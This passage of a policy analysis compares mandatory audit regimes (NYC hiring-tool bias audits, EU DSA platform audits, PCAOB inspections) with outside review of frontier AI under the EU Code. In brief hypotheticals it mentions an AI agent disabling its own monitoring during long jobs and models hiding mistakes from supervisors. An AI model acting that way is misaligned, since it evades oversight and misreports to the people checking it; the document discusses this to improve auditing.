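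METR was more critical of another Anthropic document from February 2026, a broader Risk Report. One section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes two objections:

- Previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic used. This is an undermining defeater.
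- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated it. This is an undercutting defeater, because a model could be far from replacing researchers and still make progress dangerously fast.

METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as of 27 April and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. METR (2026) promised a further review if the public version contained anything that materially affected its opinions. The text was evidently still open to revision, but METR maintained its objection to the overall argument in the updated review.

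The review also came late. METR published it on 8 May, three months after the date on Anthropic's report. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the report didn't cover. Limiting the claim to weaker models was good practice, but a review has little influence on a release if it appears after the next model is out. HSE's approach offshore was slower, but it was stricter because an operator eventually needed an accepted safety case to keep running.

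No law seems to have prompted the first of these reports. Bowman and colleagues describe it as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Office also could not yet issue fines.

The law may have had more influence on the 2026 reports, because California's publication duties had taken effect in January. But neither California law nor the Code requires a developer to publish a full argument about misalignment or to let outsiders review the unredacted version. Anthropic could stop both practices without breaking the Code, although it would still have to give the AI Office a justification under Measure 7.2.

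## Mandatory audits of algorithms and platforms

METR can review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invites it to. Some laws require outside review, and three kinds of mandatory audit have a record worth studying: those of hiring software in New York City, large online platforms in the EU, and company accounts. An auditor checks a company or product against a stated requirement, so a competent auditor may discover nothing new, but outsiders can use the audit to judge whether to believe what a company says.

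### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest share. The groups are based on sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. For tools that score candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

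Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men (30 percent) and 39 of the women (26 percent). The impact ratio for women is 26 divided by 30, or 0.87. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the four-fifths rule of thumb, so this tool looks acceptable.

But suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the auditor left them out. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 39 of 200 women (19.5 percent), and the ratio falls to 0.65. If it instead selected all 50, it selected 44.5 percent of women, a higher rate than for men.

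Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite that figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). They found both from only 11.

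The 95 percent of employers without a visible audit didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. An employer without a visible audit might not use such software, might think the law doesn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the audit deep in its website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

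Some employers probably withheld bad results. Several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought many tools on the market did worse. Employers had an incentive to withhold bad results because the maximum fine for a year of violations was about $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

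*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024. Of these, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single audit contains many ratios and the later collection was much larger.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues used the same kind of calculation as in the example above and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

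Some audits could satisfy the law and still reveal nothing about how an employer treats candidates, which is close to pure compliance theater. The rules allow test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors used a random number generator to produce scores for fake applicants. Employers can also use an audit based on data pooled from several companies, which may include few or none of their own applicants.

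However, researchers could find these faults because the audits were public and used the same metric. They could also see where auditors disagreed about the metric. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most-selected one.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department.

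The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). This could improve its checks on bias audits, but the department has to split its attention between those checks and its work on pricing, subscriptions and customer service.

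### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the service meets its obligations under the act. Some obligations are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. Others resemble the Code's, because the service must assess the systemic risks it creates, such as harm to elections or children, and choose measures to reduce them.

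A service audited under the Digital Services Act must verify that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. It must also publish the auditor's report. The first round of audits, in late 2024, covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

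Auditors grade compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and give most services an overall grade. If a grade isn't positive, they must recommend improvements. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
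| Obligations graded positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations graded positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations graded negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing services because most services failed. The grades for individual obligations are more informative. In 2025, for example, 43 percent of the audit reports had a negative grade for the duty to promptly tell people who flag illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it.

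The improvement in the grades may be smaller than it appears. The shares for the three grades add up to 100 percent, so KPMG seems to have left out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG is also one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the reports and found several serious weaknesses:

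- The auditors often skipped obligations that the European Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission might have important evidence that EY hadn't seen.
- EY left the interpretation of unclear terms to Facebook's owner, Meta. In effect, it checked Facebook against Meta's own reading of the law.
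- The auditors reported little hands-on testing. For one obligation, EY inspected a single submission through Facebook's system for reporting content.
- All three firms declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. FTI gave them while the Commission was investigating X. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and replaced the firm with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

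A company that can change auditors right after a bad report gives the next auditor a reason to be lenient. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some European audit rules require it at regular intervals.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked rules on recommendations and advertising. The auditors' methods were inconsistent and had little technical depth. They used a standard that grew out of financial auditing, inspecting documents, interviewing staff and checking that controls existed. This approach works reasonably well for a ledger, which stays the same until somebody changes it, but less well for an algorithm that responds differently to each user.

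Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users instead. To check whether a platform follows the ban on targeting ads at children, for example, an auditor could create accounts for fictional teenagers and adults, have them watch the same videos, and compare the ads they see. A platform's own explanations aren't enough. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

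Even the weaker reports contained some useful facts. Holznagel learned from one that Facebook restricts people who frequently post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and that the restriction lasts 24 hours. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used the reports to compare how platforms let influencers disclose advertising. According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), regulators also used the audits and the platforms' risk assessments to list the most common systemic risks.

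### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers another way to study platforms. To get internal data on systemic risks, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, but it then has to suggest an alternative. Researchers can also access data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts.

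The detailed rules on access to internal data took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The audits add little. KPMG found no negative opinions on Article 40 in the second round, but reported that auditors had done limited testing. In the first round, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok skipped the provision on public data because of Commission investigations. The Commission has been tougher than the auditors, fining X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, including the duty to give researchers access to public data.

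The Code gives researchers no such way to obtain Model Reports or incident reports. Under a rule like Article 40, an alignment researcher could ask the AI Office for every transcript in which a model hid a mistake from its supervisor. The company could object to releasing particular details, but it couldn't reject the researcher. Allowing this would probably require changing the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

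### What inspection did for financial audits

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. After scandals such as Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect them instead. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that the inspection results could distinguish good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that the old peer reviews could. Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors identified more problems in auditors' work on companies' internal controls, the auditors responded by giving more clients adverse opinions on those controls. According to *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the reported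 numbers more.

Inspections can also make later audits worse. Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher who worked at the PCAOB, found that firms spent more time on a client's audit and did better work after inspectors criticized it. After an audit passed, the firm spent less time on that client and quality fell, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*. Better inspection results don't necessarily mean better audits either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether better auditing explains a sharp recent drop in problems found at the four largest firms, partly because the PCAOB had published no explanation.

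### How the Code scores

Five features seem to matter most for whether people learn anything from an audit. The scores below are judgments about the Code's rules and the AI Act behind them, based on how each feature worked elsewhere.

| Feature | Experience elsewhere | The Code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set metrics | One ratio let researchers compare 116 hiring audits; platforms often defined their own standards | High standards for test quality, but no common test or limit | Low |
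| Auditor independence | X replaced a critical auditor after one report | Evaluators must be free of the company's control, but the company chooses them | Medium |
| Publication | Outsiders found many faults by reading published audits | Companies publish summaries only where necessary; evaluators control the publication of their own findings | Medium |
| Inspection of auditors | Financial auditors did better work after criticism | No regular inspection of evaluators | Low |
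| Penalties | New York's fines were small compared with the cost of a lawsuit | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but none so far | High on paper |

The table compares slightly different activities. DSA auditors check nearly everything a platform has to do but test very little of it. The Code's outside evaluators test the model, but nobody outside the company has to check whether it followed its own Framework. A Signatory could therefore get excellent outside tests and still ignore its own rule for acting on the results, and only the AI Office would be able to notice.

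The low score for inspection would be the easiest to raise. The AI Office could pick a few outside evaluations each year, ask for the code and transcripts, and publish what it thought of the evaluators' methods. These reviews would give good evaluators a reputation that doesn't depend on pleasing developers. Aobdia's results suggest that the AI Office should sometimes re-inspect evaluators who have just done well.

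The effect of penalties is harder to judge, because a large fine encourages a company to comply but also makes bad results riskier to report. New York's employers faced the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer is more likely to report bad results if it expects the AI Office to find them anyway and to penalize concealment more harshly than the results.

### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

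Researchers have wanted outside audits of AI developers for years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended them but conceded that nobody had yet established how to do them. Miles Brundage, who led that report, now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses only internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

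- At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company.
- Levels 3 and 4 require still deeper checks. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

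Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. METR's ten-day review of Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably reach level 1 at most, because METR depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence.

Several of the proposals address problems in the older regimes. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, as X appeared to do. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A body modeled on the PCAOB would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major update to a model.

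Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from the companies they buy AI from, and to settle how insurance covers AI risks so that insurers have a reason to ask for audits. Some co-authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems, which could gain business from these measures. The paper also proposes inspecting auditors, which would make that work more demanding.

### Would early standards freeze the science?

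One objection is that AI evaluation is too immature for audit standards. If a regulator writes today's tests into a rule, companies will optimize for them and auditors will have little reason to invent better ones. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that audits could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. Solarova and colleagues also accept that too much standardization could make platform audits rigid.

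New York's experience supports the objection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors may examine more than the city's rules require, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required categories of sex and race. Age and disability were optional, so employers rarely learned whether their software discriminated on those grounds.

The same could happen with AI models. Suppose a 2024 law had required auditors to approve any model that refused 95 percent of 1,000 harmful requests in a chat window. In 2026, a company could pass with an agent that refuses nearly all of those requests but disables its own monitoring during long programming jobs. The auditor could investigate the agent's behavior, but the client would be paying for extra work that could only reveal problems.

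Leaving everything open also causes problems, as the DSA audits show. Without agreed criteria, auditors accepted the platforms' definitions, and readers couldn't easily compare the results.

As with safety cases, a regulator could set the rules on honesty early and leave most of the choice of tests open. It could also decide early who can dismiss an auditor. It could require a small common set of tests that expires after a year, and reserve at least half of the auditor's time for methods the auditor chooses. The common tests would allow comparisons between companies, and the auditor's own methods could find problems that the rule-writers had not anticipated. Illinois will soon have to make similar choices for the audits its new law requires.
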